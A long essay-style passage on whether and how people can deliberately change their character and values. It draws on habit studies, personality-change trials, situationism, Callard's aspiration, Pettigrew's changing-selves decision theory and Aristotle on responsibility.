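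While the payments lasted, this group used the apps 56 minutes less a day, a 39% reduction. They still used them 19 minutes less a day in the following three weeks, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. They had predicted this lasting effect quite accurately.

If they had fully acted on that knowledge, they would have begun cutting down as soon as they heard about the payments, since breaking the habit early would have made the paid weeks easier. But Allcott and colleagues estimate that the early reduction was only 12% of what their model implies for people who fully account for the habit, and may have been zero. The researchers conclude that people can be aware of a habit and still choose as if they weren't paying attention to it.

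| Study | Did people predict the habit? | Did they act on it in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Hussam and colleagues, handwashing | Not measured | Yes before monitoring, no before extra tickets |
| Acland and Levy, gym visits | Mostly not | Not measured |
| Allcott and colleagues, phone use | Yes | Very little |

The results conflict less than they seem to. Hussam and colleagues show that families gave some weight to the future, but they don't estimate how close the families came to the best plan. Allcott and colleagues point out that people can look ahead to some extent and still have a large projection bias.

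Experience probably explains some of the difference in predictions. The phone users had been using these apps every day, and the researchers reminded them of their recent use before asking for a forecast. Those who weren't offered payments underestimated their future use by only about 4%. Nearly half of Acland and Levy's subjects hadn't been to the campus gym once in the 37 weeks before the study, so they had little recent experience to base a prediction on.

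Attention may explain why the groups acted differently. The Indian families had a date on the dispenser and a visitor who reminded them of it, and their handwashing jumped on visit days and then declined. Preparing was also easier for them, because washing with soap takes a few seconds, while a phone user who cuts down early gives up something enjoyable every day. These explanations are guesses, since no one has varied experience, reminders and how hard it is to prepare in one experiment. All three studies also measured what people did or expected to do, and a person can foresee going to the gym more often without foreseeing that they will like it.

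Even the stingy man, who set out to change, could make both of the mistakes that Acland and Levy describe. In January he may resolve to give a coin every day and overestimate how often he will do it. He may also expect that giving a coin next December will hurt as much as it does now, and quit in February because he can't face a lifetime of that pain.

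## How do people train themselves to have a different character, and does it work?

People devised methods for changing their own characters long before psychologists ran trials of them. Xunzi, Maimonides, Pascal and Franklin each described one and explained why he expected it to work.

### Steamed wood and a thousand coins

The Confucian philosopher Xunzi (third century BC) thought people are born fond of profit. In his essay on human nature, he imagines brothers with property to divide. If they follow their inborn feelings, they will fight over it, but if ritual has transformed them, they will give it up even to strangers. He considered ritual crucial for reforming people's original nature, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Xunzi*.

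Xunzi's idea of ritual includes mourning, village feasts and ordinary manners. A learner performs the prescribed forms under a teacher, and Xunzi expects this to change the learner's feelings as well as his conduct. Mourning rites, for instance, draw out more grief in people who feel too little and set a day to stop for people who might otherwise grieve forever.

Xunzi expects the method to work because he thinks all goodness comes from effort. His word for what people add to their nature is *wei*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy translates as "artifice". Buckingham's *Xunzi on Crafting Ourselves* quotes a version in which people's "goodness is a matter of deliberate effort", and crooked wood needs a press frame to straighten it. Xunzi's carpenter steams the wood first, whereas Aristotle's bent stick might spring back. Xunzi says elsewhere that a piece of wood bent into a wheel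 stays round even after it dries in the sun.

In a passage reproduced in Sefaria's *Reigniting the Soul of Philanthropy*, the twelfth-century Jewish philosopher and physician Maimonides compares a man who gives a thousand gold coins to one deserving person with a man who gives one coin on each of a thousand occasions. Both give the same sum, but Maimonides says the second man becomes more generous because he has repeated the act a thousand times. Ohr Somayach's *Pirkei Avot* explains that the large gift comes from one great inspiration, which fades if nothing reinforces it. In Becker and Murphy's model, by contrast, the single large gift would raise the stock at least as much as the thousand small ones, because the stock depends on the amount given rather than the number of decisions to give.

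The stingy man's daily coin fits this advice well, but Maimonides also thought that a miser needs stronger treatment. In his *Eight Chapters*, he says that a miser should spend lavishly again and again until his stinginess has gone and he is almost a spendthrift, and then return to ordinary generosity. This turns Aristotle's advice about bent wood into a course of treatment with a stopping point. Maimonides thought that a spendthrift needs a milder version of the opposite treatment, because it is easier to become generous from extravagance than from stinginess. Together, the two pieces of advice suggest giving often and in uncomfortably large amounts, which few people could afford for long.

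### Holy water and a chart of faults

In the posthumous *Pensées*, the French mathematician Blaise Pascal (d. 1662) addresses a man who accepts that he ought to bet on God's existence but can't believe. Pascal tells him that more proofs won't help, because his passions are in the way, and advises him to do what other doubters did before they believed, such as "taking the holy water, having masses said". He thinks people are partly automatons, and that custom trains this automatic part of them, which then changes what they believe without their noticing.

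Pascal wants to change the man's passions and beliefs, though he promises that the man will also become honest, humble and generous. He warns that the practice will "deaden your acuteness". The man replies that he fears this, and Pascal asks what he has to lose. One answer is the ability to notice if the practice is leading him astray, which a man who gives every day to a badly run shelter would need.

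*Benjamin Franklin 13 Virtues*, an excerpt from the American printer and statesman's autobiography, describes how he tried to improve his own character. As a young man, Franklin decided to live without committing any fault, but he found that knowing right from wrong wasn't enough, because "habit took the advantage of inattention". So he listed thirteen virtues, from temperance to humility, and gave each one a page in a small notebook. Every page had a column for each day of the week and a row for each virtue, and each evening he marked a black spot for every fault he had committed.

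Franklin thought that working on all thirteen virtues at once would divide his attention, so he concentrated on avoiding faults in one each week and made no special effort with the others. A full course took thirteen weeks. He put temperance first because he thought it would give him the clear head he needed to resist his other habits.

Franklin was surprised by how many faults he had, but had the satisfaction of seeing them diminish. He never became orderly, and in old age he called himself incorrigible about it. He concluded that he had fallen far short of perfection but was a better and happier man for having tried. This is one man's memory of a project he began about fifty years earlier, and we can't know how he would have turned out without the notebook.

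Franklin admitted that he had little success in becoming humble, but a good deal in appearing so. He gave up words like "certainly" and said "I conceive" or "I apprehend" instead. At first this went against his inclination, but it became so easy that he believed nobody had heard him say anything dogmatic for fifty years. He thought that he was still proud, and that if he ever overcame his pride he would probably be proud of his humility.

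### Weekly challenges

Hudson, Briley and colleagues (2018), in *You Have to Follow Through*, tested a scheme rather like Franklin's on 377 students over a 15-week semester. Each student chose traits to work on, typically two, from the "Big Five" that psychologists commonly use to describe personality: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness to experience. A website offered small, specific challenges, such as introducing yourself to someone new. Students accepted up to four a week, reported a week later how often they had done each one, and rated their own personalities every time they logged on.

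Accepting more challenges didn't help unless students completed them. According to the researchers' model, a student who completed two extraversion challenges a week would end the semester 0.17 standard deviations more extraverted, while one who completed none would become slightly less extraverted. Conscientiousness and emotional stability followed the same pattern. For agreeableness, the link between completing challenges and trait change was too uncertain to rely on, and for openness it was slightly negative. Among students who completed equally many challenges, those who had accepted more, and so left more unfinished, tended to decline in the trait they were trying to increase.

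Harder challenges did not, on the whole, predict more change than easy ones. This slightly supports Maimonides' preference for many small gifts. It provides little evidence about his treatment for misers, because the students picked challenges that suited them and nobody attempted anything like a course of extravagance.

Hudson and colleagues did not randomly assign students to complete more or fewer challenges, and a student who was becoming more outgoing anyway would probably have found it easier to complete challenges such as talking to strangers. Only 115 students were still taking part in the fifteenth week. Hudson and Fraley had earlier run two randomised experiments, reported in *Volitional personality trait change* (2015). One programme failed, but the other, which taught students to make if-then plans for particular situations, helped them change in the direction they wanted.

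If completing the actions matters, it may also matter whether people find them rewarding. *Adherence to Personal Resolutions Across Time, Culture, and Goal Domains* followed American adults for a year after they made New Year's resolutions. They mostly kept the resolutions they found rewarding to pursue, and how useful they thought the goal was mattered less. This is discouraging for a stingy man trying to become generous, because he starts out disliking the daily task even though the goal is useful.

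### Do friends notice?

Stieger, Flückiger and colleagues (2021) ran a randomised trial with 1,523 people, reported in *Changing personality traits with the help of a digital personality change intervention*. Participants picked a trait to increase or decrease and used a smartphone app for three months. The researchers also asked participants' friends and relatives about them. The trial's protocol, *PEACH, a smartphone- and conversational agent-based coaching intervention for intentional personality change*, describes a chatbot that talked with participants twice a day, set small exercises, helped them make if-then plans and asked them to reflect on how they were doing.

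| Aim | Change in self-ratings | Change in observers' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Increase a trait | 0.52 standard deviations | 0.35 standard deviations |
| Decrease a trait | −0.58 standard deviations | −0.22, not statistically significant |

The changes were still there three months after the programme ended. The University of Zurich team suggests that observers missed the decreases because many of these participants wanted to become less emotionally unstable, which is hard to see from the outside.

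The observers' ratings are the best evidence from this trial that people changed more than their questionnaire answers. But participants chose the observers, who may well have known about the app and what their friend hoped to change. The control group also waited only one month before getting the app, so the randomised comparison can't show how much of the change at three months, or at the follow-up, was due to the programme.

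An in-person course produced larger gains in emotional stability. Küchler, Borgdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Personality intervention affects emotional stability and extraversion similarly in older and younger adults*, followed 165 people in Heidelberg through eight weekly two-hour sessions. Participants' average self-rating for emotional stability rose from about 2.9 to 3.25 on a five-point scale, and was about 3.3 a year later among the 100 who still answered. People over 50 changed as much as people under 43.

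The researchers also tested how quickly people pair words like "calm" with themselves. This test showed a small rise in extraversion but none in emotional stability. People whose sociable behaviour increased more from week to week didn't have a larger increase in how extraverted they saw themselves, which is a problem for the view that practice produces the trait. For emotional stability, however, the weekly changes did predict the overall change.

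### The people who were still waiting

People who sign up for a personality course want to change and probably expect to, so the comparison group matters. In *What explains personality change intervention effects?*, Krämer, Hopwood and colleagues (2025) report three online studies with 2,094 people in all. They assigned some people to three months of exercises in self-improvement and others to exercises in self-acceptance. Both groups came to rate themselves closer to the person they wanted to be, but people on the waiting list changed about as much.

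Oddly, learning to accept oneself raised people's scores, just as learning to improve oneself did. Waiting had a similar effect, which suggests that much of the change came from who volunteered and what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. In their third study, Krämer and colleagues named the wording of the recruitment material as one possible cause.

*Can personality be deliberately changed?* describes a larger trial, in which 3,434 adults did eight weeks of online training in a character strength of their choice, did a placebo programme, or were put on a waiting list. The training group reported showing the chosen strength more in the short term than the other two groups. But when people rated the strength as a lasting trait, the training group had gained no more than the placebo group, though both had gained more than the waiting-list group. Reports from friends and relatives showed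 no difference between the three groups.

This comparison with a placebo group is stronger evidence than the smartphone trial because it separates the effect of the training from the effect of being in a programme. The placebo group's gains might still be real, since any structured activity may lead people to reflect on themselves and act differently. If so, the particular actions people practise matter less than Xunzi, Maimonides or Franklin thought.

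In *Improving conscientiousness through a smartphone app and telecoaching intervention*, people who received an app and coaching for twelve weeks rated themselves much more conscientious afterwards, while the waiting group didn't change. But only 44 people finished, and more than half of them had multiple sclerosis.

Few researchers have tried to train generosity or similar traits. In a 2026 paper, Kemmerly and Jayawickreme reported that 87 people who worked on compassion for five weeks, using if-then plans and reflecting on their progress every three days, rated themselves as more compassionate. The study had no randomised control group, and the follow-up came only two weeks later. People may also want this kind of training less than other kinds. *Do People Want to Be More Moral?* found that 800 people wanted to change morally relevant traits, such as honesty and compassion, less than traits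 like anxiety and sociability. The people who knew them well had the same priorities for them.

### After four weeks at the gym

Personality trials mostly rely on what people say about themselves. In 2021, Katherine Milkman and colleagues instead counted gym visits by 61,293 members of an American fitness chain. They ran a "megastudy", an experiment that tests many programmes at once on the same population, using 54 four-week digital programmes that thirty scientists had designed to encourage exercise.

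Of the 54 four-week programmes, 45% raised weekly gym visits while they ran by a statistically significant amount, between 9% and 27%. The most successful one paid people a tiny bonus for coming back after a missed workout. Only 8%, or about four programmes, had a detectable effect after the four weeks ended, and we would expect one or two to pass such a test by chance.

The other 50 or so may have had lasting effects too small to detect, since the programmes averaged only about 1,100 people each. Among the programmes that worked while they ran, Milkman and colleagues found that about as much of the effect lasted afterwards as in earlier research. So the main problem may have been that the programmes changed people's behaviour little while they ran. Charness and Gneezy had required a much bigger change from their students.

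### The hurried seminarians

Around 2000, the philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris raised a more basic doubt. They argued for situationism, the view that what people do depends much more on their circumstances than on broad traits such as generosity or honesty. If they are right, a stingy man who tries to become generous may be trying to acquire a trait that hardly anybody has.

The argument that situations shape behavior more than character does relies on experiments in which something trivial greatly changed how many people helped a stranger. In 1973 John Darley and Daniel Batson sent 40 theology students across a campus to give a talk, some of them on the parable of the Good Samaritan. Each passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing. Of the students who thought they had plenty of time, 63% offered some help, compared with 10% of those who thought they were late. Alice Isen and Paula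 Levin tested whether people leaving a phone booth would help a woman pick up papers she had dropped. Of the 16 who had just found a dime in the booth, 14 helped, compared with one of the 25 who hadn't.

Harman doubted that there was good evidence for ordinary character traits. Doris accepted "local" traits, which hold in one narrow kind of situation. On his view, a man who gave at a collection box for a year would probably become generous at collection boxes, but we could infer little from this about what he would do when a friend asked him for a loan.

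Some of the evidence is weak. Two later attempts to repeat the dime experiment in the 1970s failed to find the effect, and 40 students is a small sample. A better objection to the conclusion is that a single act is a poor measure of a trait, just as one exam question is a poor measure of how well somebody knows French. Peter Meindl and colleagues tracked college students for nine days and found that students' reports of how honest, compassionate or fair they were at one point in the day predicted their reports later that day, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.74. These are also self-reports, and a student's circumstances may not change much between noon and four o'clock.

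Kamtekar and others object that the experimenters counted outward behaviour and ignored how people understood their situation. A student who hurried past may have been torn between helping the man in the doorway and reaching the people waiting for him. A third reply is that virtue was always supposed to be rare, so Aristotle would not have expected most theology students to have it. This defends the theory of virtue but gives little encouragement to someone who hopes to become virtuous by practising.

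I think the situationists are right that a trait learned in one setting may not carry over to others. Their experiments don't show that it can't carry over, because nobody trained the students beforehand. Anyone who takes this worry seriously should practise in many settings. A stingy man could put money in a donation box, pay for a colleague's lunch and leave a decent tip, though each action would then take longer to become a habit.

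Doris, by contrast, advises someone whose partner is away to decline a flirtatious colleague's dinner invitation rather than trust themselves to stay faithful at dinner. By the same logic, the stingy man should arrange his life so that giving is easy, and keep taking the route to work that passes the box.

### New character, new self-description or new surroundings?

A higher score on a personality questionnaire could mean that someone's dispositions have changed, or that they describe the same dispositions differently. Hudson and colleagues admit that students who saw themselves completing challenges may have concluded that they had changed when they hadn't. The results from the waiting lists and the placebo suggest that people often make this kind of mistake. Reports of change from friends who didn't know about a programme would be stronger evidence, but the largest trial to include reports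 from friends and relatives found no difference between training and placebo.

There is some evidence from psychotherapy that traits themselves can change. *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention* cites a review of 207 studies of clinical treatments, which found marked changes over an average of 24 weeks, mainly lower neuroticism. But Hudson and colleagues point out that depression may lower people's extraversion scores while it lasts, so successful treatment could restore a patient's old personality rather than give them a new one.

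Changed surroundings are harder to rule out as an explanation, because people who act differently also change what happens to them. Hudson and colleagues mention that one lunch date might begin a lasting friendship. If a shy student accepts a challenge to ask a classmate to lunch, and the classmate keeps inviting her to things for the next two years, she would rate herself as more sociable, and her family would agree. But she might still be as reluctant to speak to strangers as before, and nobody would find out until the friend moved away.

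## Can it be rational to work towards wanting something you do not yet want?

Suppose the stingy man's training works, and after some years he cares whether strangers have a bed for the night. He will then have a good reason to give. But when he starts training, he cares about them little or not at all, so it is unclear what reason he has to become someone who does.

A man training himself to value helping strangers for their own sake might justify the training by something he already values, such as thinking well of himself, but then it only serves an old desire. He might instead point to the value he is trying to acquire, but since he doesn't hold it yet, it doesn't seem to be a reason he has.

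In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, the philosopher Agnes Callard (2018) adapts a version of this dilemma from Galen Strawson, who was arguing against moral responsibility. She imagines a person who values some end E and comes to value M as a means to it. This person has only worked out what valuing E required. But if the person hated M beforehand, learning that M leads to E doesn't explain why she embraced M instead of giving up E. If she cared about E more than she hated M, her old values decided the matter. If nothing in her old values decided it, she changed on a whim, and the result was luck.

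Callard thinks that changing one's own values has two requirements. The new value can't depend on the old ones, or nothing has really changed. But more than chance must connect the earlier and later selves, or the change isn't the person's own work. These requirements create a dilemma if we assume that only the old values could connect the two selves.

### Approving of a value and cultivating it

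Stepping back and approving of a value does not seem to be a way to acquire it. Suppose a woman values honesty, friendship and thrift, and asks whether thrift is worth valuing. If she consults all her values, she judges thrift partly by the value she already places on it. She could instead ask whether someone who valued only honesty and friendship should also value thrift, but she isn't that person, so the answer doesn't settle what she should do.

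She could also check whether her values fit together, and conclude that she ought to care about strangers. Callard replies that this changes only her opinion about what she ought to value. The stingy man already had such an opinion before he first put a coin in the box.

Callard uses the term self-cultivation for changing oneself by acting on an opinion one already holds. It is close to what Jon Elster calls character planning, the deliberate shaping of one's own desires. Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, gives an example from her own life. She was a vegetarian, and while visiting relatives in Hungary she kept having to refuse food they had cooked. She decided that a good guest would eat it and enjoy it, so she set out to change her habits and her tastes. She valued hospitality the whole time and could see in advance what she would gain.

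Callard accepts that self-cultivation is common and rational, but argues that it can't explain where a value like hospitality came from. If she had cultivated hospitality to serve an earlier value, we could ask where that value came from. Eventually we would get back to a child too young to cultivate anything.

### The music student

Callard's alternative is *aspiration*, which means working to acquire a value that one does not yet fully hold or understand. Her main example is a student in a music appreciation class. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, retells it with two students he names Brad and Jane. Both want a good grade. Brad would be happy to get one without learning to appreciate music, but Jane wants to value music for its own sake. She doesn't yet, so she may have to force herself to listen to symphonies and promise herself chocolate if she keeps going.

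If Jane said she was listening because music is valuable in itself, she would be pretending to love it more than she does. If she mentioned only the grade, she would sound like Brad. Callard thinks Jane can't just give both reasons either, since that would describe a music lover, and it would be strange for a music lover to be taking a music appreciation class.

Callard (2016), in *Proleptic Reasons*, concludes that Jane has one reason with two faces. The proximate face reflects what appeals to her now, such as a good grade. The distal face reflects the motives of the person she is trying to become, and only that person will fully see it. Callard calls this a *proleptic*, or roughly anticipatory, reason. She argues that it conflicts with "internalism" about reasons, the view that people can work out what they have reason to do by reasoning well from their present desires.

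In Callard's account, the later self sets the standard because it understands the value, and the earlier self tries to live up to it. On the theories she rejects, the earlier self sets the standard for the later one, as when a father promises his son fireworks and then has to keep his word. Her account meets both requirements, because the two selves are connected but the new value doesn't depend on the old values.

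Her view doesn't require the future to cause the past, because Jane's present thoughts and desires can cause all the changes in her. Jane's future understanding of music determines whether those thoughts and desires were on the right track. Similarly, someone learning French can mispronounce a word by the standards of the fluent speaker she hopes to become, although that speaker doesn't exist yet.

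Whether the stingy man is an aspirant depends on what he would settle for. Suppose a therapist offered to stop him minding that he is stingy. If he only wants to think better of himself, the therapy would work as well as a year of putting money in the box, and his project is self-cultivation, like joining a gym to improve one's health. If he would feel that the therapy left something out, he may already have some sense that the people in the shelter matter.

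### Do ordinary reasons suffice?

Katsafanas agrees that people work to acquire new values, but he doubts that they need a special kind of reason to do so. He once detested running, though he liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and facing a challenge. He wanted to enjoy the running itself. As he kept at it, running became easier, and he began to enjoy things he hadn't noticed before, such as a sense of control over his fatigue. Eventually he loved running for its own sake. He had ordinary reasons to run at each stage, and he gained more of them as he changed.

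He also points out that ordinary reasons often combine without simply adding up. Nobody thinks we need a new theory of reasons to understand a skilled athlete who wants to win but also wants opponents who might beat her. She wouldn't be satisfied by beating children, or by putting stones in her socks to make the game harder.

Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, objects that a learner like Jane already has some interest in music. Perhaps a piece she once heard made her curious, or she wants to know what her friends seem to get out of music that she doesn't. She has these reasons now, even if she can't say exactly what she hopes to gain, just as someone ordering liver and onions for the first time can't say exactly what she will get.

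Wolfson complains that Callard credits aspirants with a partial grasp of the value and then describes a student who seems to have no grasp of it. She bribes herself to sit through concerts and feels guilty that she doesn't enjoy them, so she seems to care more about her own shortcomings than about music. The same would be true of the stingy man if he felt only shame on the first morning. Wolfson allows that people can begin irrationally and later have good reason to continue, once they have produced a real desire in themselves.

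Callard had anticipated the objection that aspirants start with some appreciation. She compares their footing to standing in the spongy mud of a swamp, and concedes that critics could fairly ask her to explain the metaphor. Her evidence is university students, who aren't like informed shoppers, because they go to university partly to find out what is worth wanting, but aren't as passive as small children either. This is good evidence that people work towards values they only half understand. Katsafanas and Wolfson don't deny this, but they argue that half-understanding a value is enough to provide an ordinary reason.

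Callard has a better reply, which is that the later self should set the standard because it understands the goal better. Suppose Jane wants to learn to appreciate music, but comes to enjoy concerts only because she likes dressing up for them. She would have missed what she was after, but her present idea of music may be too vague to explain why. Someone who understood music could explain it.

Katsafanas could answer that Jane already wants whatever music lovers get from music, just as a diner can want what the people at the next table are having without knowing what it is. This seems right, so Callard probably doesn't need a new kind of reason. But Callard is right that Jane has to measure her progress against an understanding she doesn't yet have.

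The original dilemma now looks weaker. An astronomer uses her existing beliefs to decide where to point a telescope, but what she sees may not follow from them. Her new belief is then neither derived from her old ones nor arbitrary. If practice can show people what is good about an activity, as Aristotle thought on Burnyeat's reading, then the stingy man can start practising for reasons he already has and end up with a value he couldn't have derived from them.

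This answer holds only if there is something for him to discover. If a year at the box only makes giving feel pleasant, much as a low-salt diet makes people prefer less salty soup, he has changed without learning that anything is worth caring about.

### Choosing an experience you can't imagine

The philosopher L. A. Paul raised a different problem in 2014, about experiences that change both what people know and what they want. Her main example is becoming a parent. Pettigrew (2018) explains Paul's argument in *Choosing for Changing Selves*. A person who has tasted chocolate and strawberry ice cream can choose between them by imagining each. Someone without children can't imagine being a parent in this way, because people can only learn what it is like by becoming parents. So he can't know how much he would value it, which the standard theory of rational choice requires him to know. Becoming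 a parent may also change what he wants, so it is unclear whether he should go by his present values or his later ones.

Paul suggests that people could choose according to whether they want to discover what the new life is like. Callard objects that this gives a person the same reason to emigrate as to have a child. Pettigrew objects that it ignores everything else people care about, such as whether the choice is morally good.

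Pettigrew thinks people can treat uncertainty about their own future values like uncertainty about the weather. In his simplified example, a man who is thinking of adopting a child learns that 10% of parents value being a parent at 10, 60% value it at 3, and 30% value it at −12. If he has no better information about himself, he can use these figures as probabilities:

$$0.1 \times 10 + 0.6 \times 3 + 0.3 \times (-12) = -0.8$$

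He can then compare −0.8 with the value he puts on staying childless.

Paul replies that someone who chose like this would be alienated from his own decision, because he would be relying on other people's values. Pettigrew answers that the chooser uses the statistics only as evidence about his own values. The philosopher Sarah Moss makes the more practical objection that other statistics may fit him better. Adoptive parents, or parents with as much help from relatives as he would have, may differ a good deal from parents in general. The stingy man would also have difficulty if he asked around, because people who tried to become generous and gave up may be less keen to talk about it.

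Better statistics wouldn't settle which values he should go by. Callard reports the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's view that such a choice involves two personalities with different reasons, and that favouring either would be arbitrary.

### Averaging over past and future selves

Becker and Murphy avoid this problem by giving each person one fixed ranking of whole lives. Pettigrew accepts that people's values really change, and treats a person as something like a company run by a series of chief executives. The present self makes the decisions, but makes them on behalf of all the selves. It should use its own beliefs about what will happen, since these already take account of what it knows. But it should value each outcome by a weighted average:

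$$U(o) = \alpha_1 u_1(o) + \alpha_2 u_2(o) + \dots + \alpha_n u_n(o)$$

Here $u_i(o)$ is how much self $i$ values outcome $o$, and the weights $\alpha_i$ lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

In one of Pettigrew's examples, Aneri has to choose between becoming a conservation officer and becoming a police officer. Conservation suits her and always will, so all her selves value it at 6. Police work leaves less room for her own initiative, so at present she values it at 2. But people's values tend to adapt to their jobs, and if she joins the police she will come to value the work at 18. Let $w$ be the weight she gives to that future self. Police work is then worth

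$$2(1-w) + 18w = 2 + 16w$$

which is more than 6 only if $w$ is more than a quarter.

| Weight on her future self | Police | Conservation | What she should choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.6 | 6 | Conservation |
| 0.25 | 6.0 | 6 | Either |
| 0.40 | 8.4 | 6 | Police |

The table makes sense only if 18 for the later Aneri and 2 for the present one are on the same scale, and some philosophers doubt that we can compare selves this way. The result also depends heavily on $w$. Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to selves who share more of one's memories and values, and to past selves whose sacrifices one now benefits from. In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), he admits that this leaves "a lot of wiggle room". So it can be rational for Aneri either to work towards wanting something she doesn't yet want or to refuse.

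Under the rule about shared values, a future self counts for less the more its values differ from Aneri's. Without this rule, she might have to adopt whatever values would be easiest to satisfy, such as a contented acceptance of injustice. But the rule also makes it harder to justify a large change for the better.

The stingy man is better placed than Aneri because he already wants to change. He is more like Pettigrew's Giang, who values seriousness in everything but would like to care a little more about frivolity. Giang expects to change gradually if he spends time with a friend who balances the two well. His present desire already gives him a reason to see more of her, so the choice depends less on how much weight he gives his future self.

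### When the trial changes the judge

Practice makes Paul's problem easier, because people can try a little and stop. Wolfson notes that a student can drop a music class, but a parent has no equivalent way out. Babysitting is only a partial trial, because having a child differs from it in more than length. The stingy man will know within a week what it is like to give a coin every morning. He won't yet know what it is like to care about strangers, but he can find that out gradually.

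However, the trial may change the person who has to judge it. Suppose Aneri gives her future self a weight of 0.2. Police work is worth 5.2 to her, so she should turn it down. But first she tries the training for three months, and by the end she values police work at 4 instead of 2. If she gives no weight to her past selves and still gives 0.2 to her future one, police work is now worth

$$0.8 \times 4 + 0.2 \times 18 = 6.8$$

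and she should join. The numbers for the trial are invented, but they show how a few months can reverse the decision even if the weights stay the same. And if Aneri follows Pettigrew's advice about shared values, she will now give her future self more weight than before, because they have more in common.

Whether she is right to join depends on why her estimate of the work changed. If she found that the work calls for more judgement than she had thought, her first estimate was a mistake and she should use the new one. But if she only picked up the attitudes of the people around her, the trial has already caused part of the change it was supposed to help her decide about.

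She may not be able to tell which of these happened. Thomason (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard's "Aspiration"*, describes someone in a yoga class who can't tell whether she is starting to feel relaxed or just telling herself so. Her friends may not be able to tell either. Thomason thinks it may become clearer with time, but by then the practice will also have had longer to change her.

Being pleased with a change afterwards doesn't prove that it was good. Pettigrew reports that L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein worried in 2019 about government nudges that people approve of only because the nudges altered their values. In his book, Pettigrew imagines choosing between a spy thriller and a romantic novel. He now prefers the romance, but knows he will be glad of his choice whichever he reads. Since he would be glad either way, he should follow his present preference and read the romance.

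He argues that regret is no better a guide. One of his characters knows that writing a novel will raise her literary standards until her own novel no longer meets them. Similarly, if the stingy man becomes generous, he may be embarrassed by how little he used to give, but his embarrassment wouldn't show that he should have kept the money.

A good theory of gradual practice has to allow that someone may stop partway, and that the way they judge whether to continue may change as they go. Katsafanas and Wolfson can easily explain stopping. Wolfson has abandoned projects after realising that he didn't care about them. But the balance of Aneri's reasons shifts whether she has learned something or has only absorbed her colleagues' attitudes, so Katsafanas and Wolfson would also need to explain which shifts are improvements.

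Callard can also allow for stopping, since she once trained as a classicist and calls that career "brief and doomed". She also explains why a person's later self should count for more as a judge, which is that it understands the value better. But this holds only if there is a real value to understand. Callard accepts that restriction, and according to Thomason she denies that anyone can aspire to be a gangster. A beginner who is losing interest can't yet know whether she has failed to see the activity's value or it has none.

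Pettigrew's theory accommodates both facts most easily, because Aneri can redo the calculation whenever she likes and include her earlier selves. If she gives a weight of 0.5 to the self who valued police work at 2, and 0.3 to her present self, police work scores only 5.8 and she should still refuse. But Pettigrew would ordinarily give a past self that much weight only if Aneri owed it something, and she can't learn from a weighted average which of her selves is right about police work.

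The stingy man could protect himself by writing down in January what would make him stop, such as falling behind on rent or finding out the shelter is badly run, and giving the note to a friend who doesn't put money in the box. If he wants to tear it up in June, the friend can ask him what he has learned since January.

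## Does it matter whether a desire was acquired by practice or by direct intervention?

If a stingy man becomes generous after a year of putting coins in a charity box, his friends will probably give him some credit. They might give him less if he had taken a pill instead. If somebody had slipped the pill into his coffee, his friends might doubt that the generosity was really his. So we can ask both whether he is responsible for his new desire and whether it is his own.

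### Letting go of a stone

In Book 3, chapter 5, of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that people are responsible for their characters. It is up to us whether we act nobly or basely, and acting in these ways makes us good or bad, so it is up to us whether we become good or bad. He adds that lawmakers punish people even for ignorance if they brought it on themselves. Drunk offenders, for example, get double penalties because they could have stayed sober.

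Aristotle argues that a careless man became careless by living slackly, so he can't excuse himself by saying he is simply that kind of man. Athletes in training show that people become what they practise, and Aristotle thinks only a "thoroughly senseless person" could fail to see this. He concludes that a man who knowingly does what will make him unjust becomes unjust voluntarily.

Aristotle argues that someone who has become unjust can't become just again merely by wishing to. He compares such a person to a man who fell ill after ignoring his doctors, and to someone who has thrown a stone. The thrower can't take the stone back, but it was up to him whether to throw it. On this view, a miser may be to blame for being a miser even if he can no longer change.

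A harder objection is that everyone pursues what seems good to them, and what seems good depends on their character. If money looks like the best thing in the world to a miser, it seems unfair to blame him for pursuing it. Aristotle replies that if the miser is somehow responsible for his character, he is also somehow responsible for how things look to him. If he isn't, nobody deserves blame for vice or credit for virtue. This shows only that we can't reject the blame and keep the credit. Aristotle himself claims only that we are "somehow partly responsible" for our states of character.

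Aristotle concedes that we control our actions from beginning to end but control only the beginning of our states of character, because their gradual growth is no more obvious than that of an illness. He thinks we are still responsible for them, since we could have acted differently. But a man can know that habits form character and still not notice that he is becoming stingy as he repeatedly avoids buying a round of drinks. It is unclear how much of this change he has to foresee before we can blame him for it.

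### Jeff the Jerk and Greg the Greedy

Philosophers usually approach this problem with the example of a drunk driver. A man gets so drunk at a party that he can't control his car, and he hits a pedestrian. We trace his responsibility back to his decision to drink, when he had control and could foresee the danger.

Vargas (2005), in *The Trouble with Tracing*, argues that many cases that seem to call for tracing lack this element of foresight. In his best-known example, Jeff decides at fifteen that girls like jerks, sets out to become more like one, and succeeds within a school year. In middle age he has to lay off some employees, and he does it rudely and inconsiderately. Jeff seems blameworthy, though by now he may be too insensitive to act otherwise, and no fifteen-year-old could have foreseen the layoffs. Vargas concludes that we must give up tracing, rethink how much foresight responsibility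 requires, or accept that people are responsible less often than we suppose.

Fischer and Tognazzini (2009), in *The Truth about Tracing*, doubt that Jeff has lost control, since we normally assume that even a thorough jerk can restrain himself. But even if he has, they think that to be responsible for what he does now, he only needed to foresee that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat some people badly. Similarly, someone who gets drunk is responsible for what he does next even if he didn't know in advance what it would be.

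This reply depends on Jeff having made a decision. *More Trouble with Tracing* (Shabo, 2014) describes Greg, who never made one. Greg copied the popular children at a new school and became smug. He later outgrew the sneering, but by then he could no longer take seriously the interests of people he considered beneath him. As an adult, he recommends needless job cuts, hoping for a slightly larger bonus. Shabo considers twelve moments in Greg's history and finds none at which Greg should have foreseen this.

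Shabo still blames Greg, because at each stage Greg ignored reasons to consider other people's feelings, which made him less likely to notice the next warning. His responsibility built up gradually as his character formed. Shabo suggests we keep the foresight requirement for pivotal episodes, such as a night of drinking, and drop it for characters that form gradually. This suggestion fits Aristotle's comparison with illness well. It also means blaming people for something they couldn't have predicted, and Shabo allows that Greg may deserve less blame for that reason.

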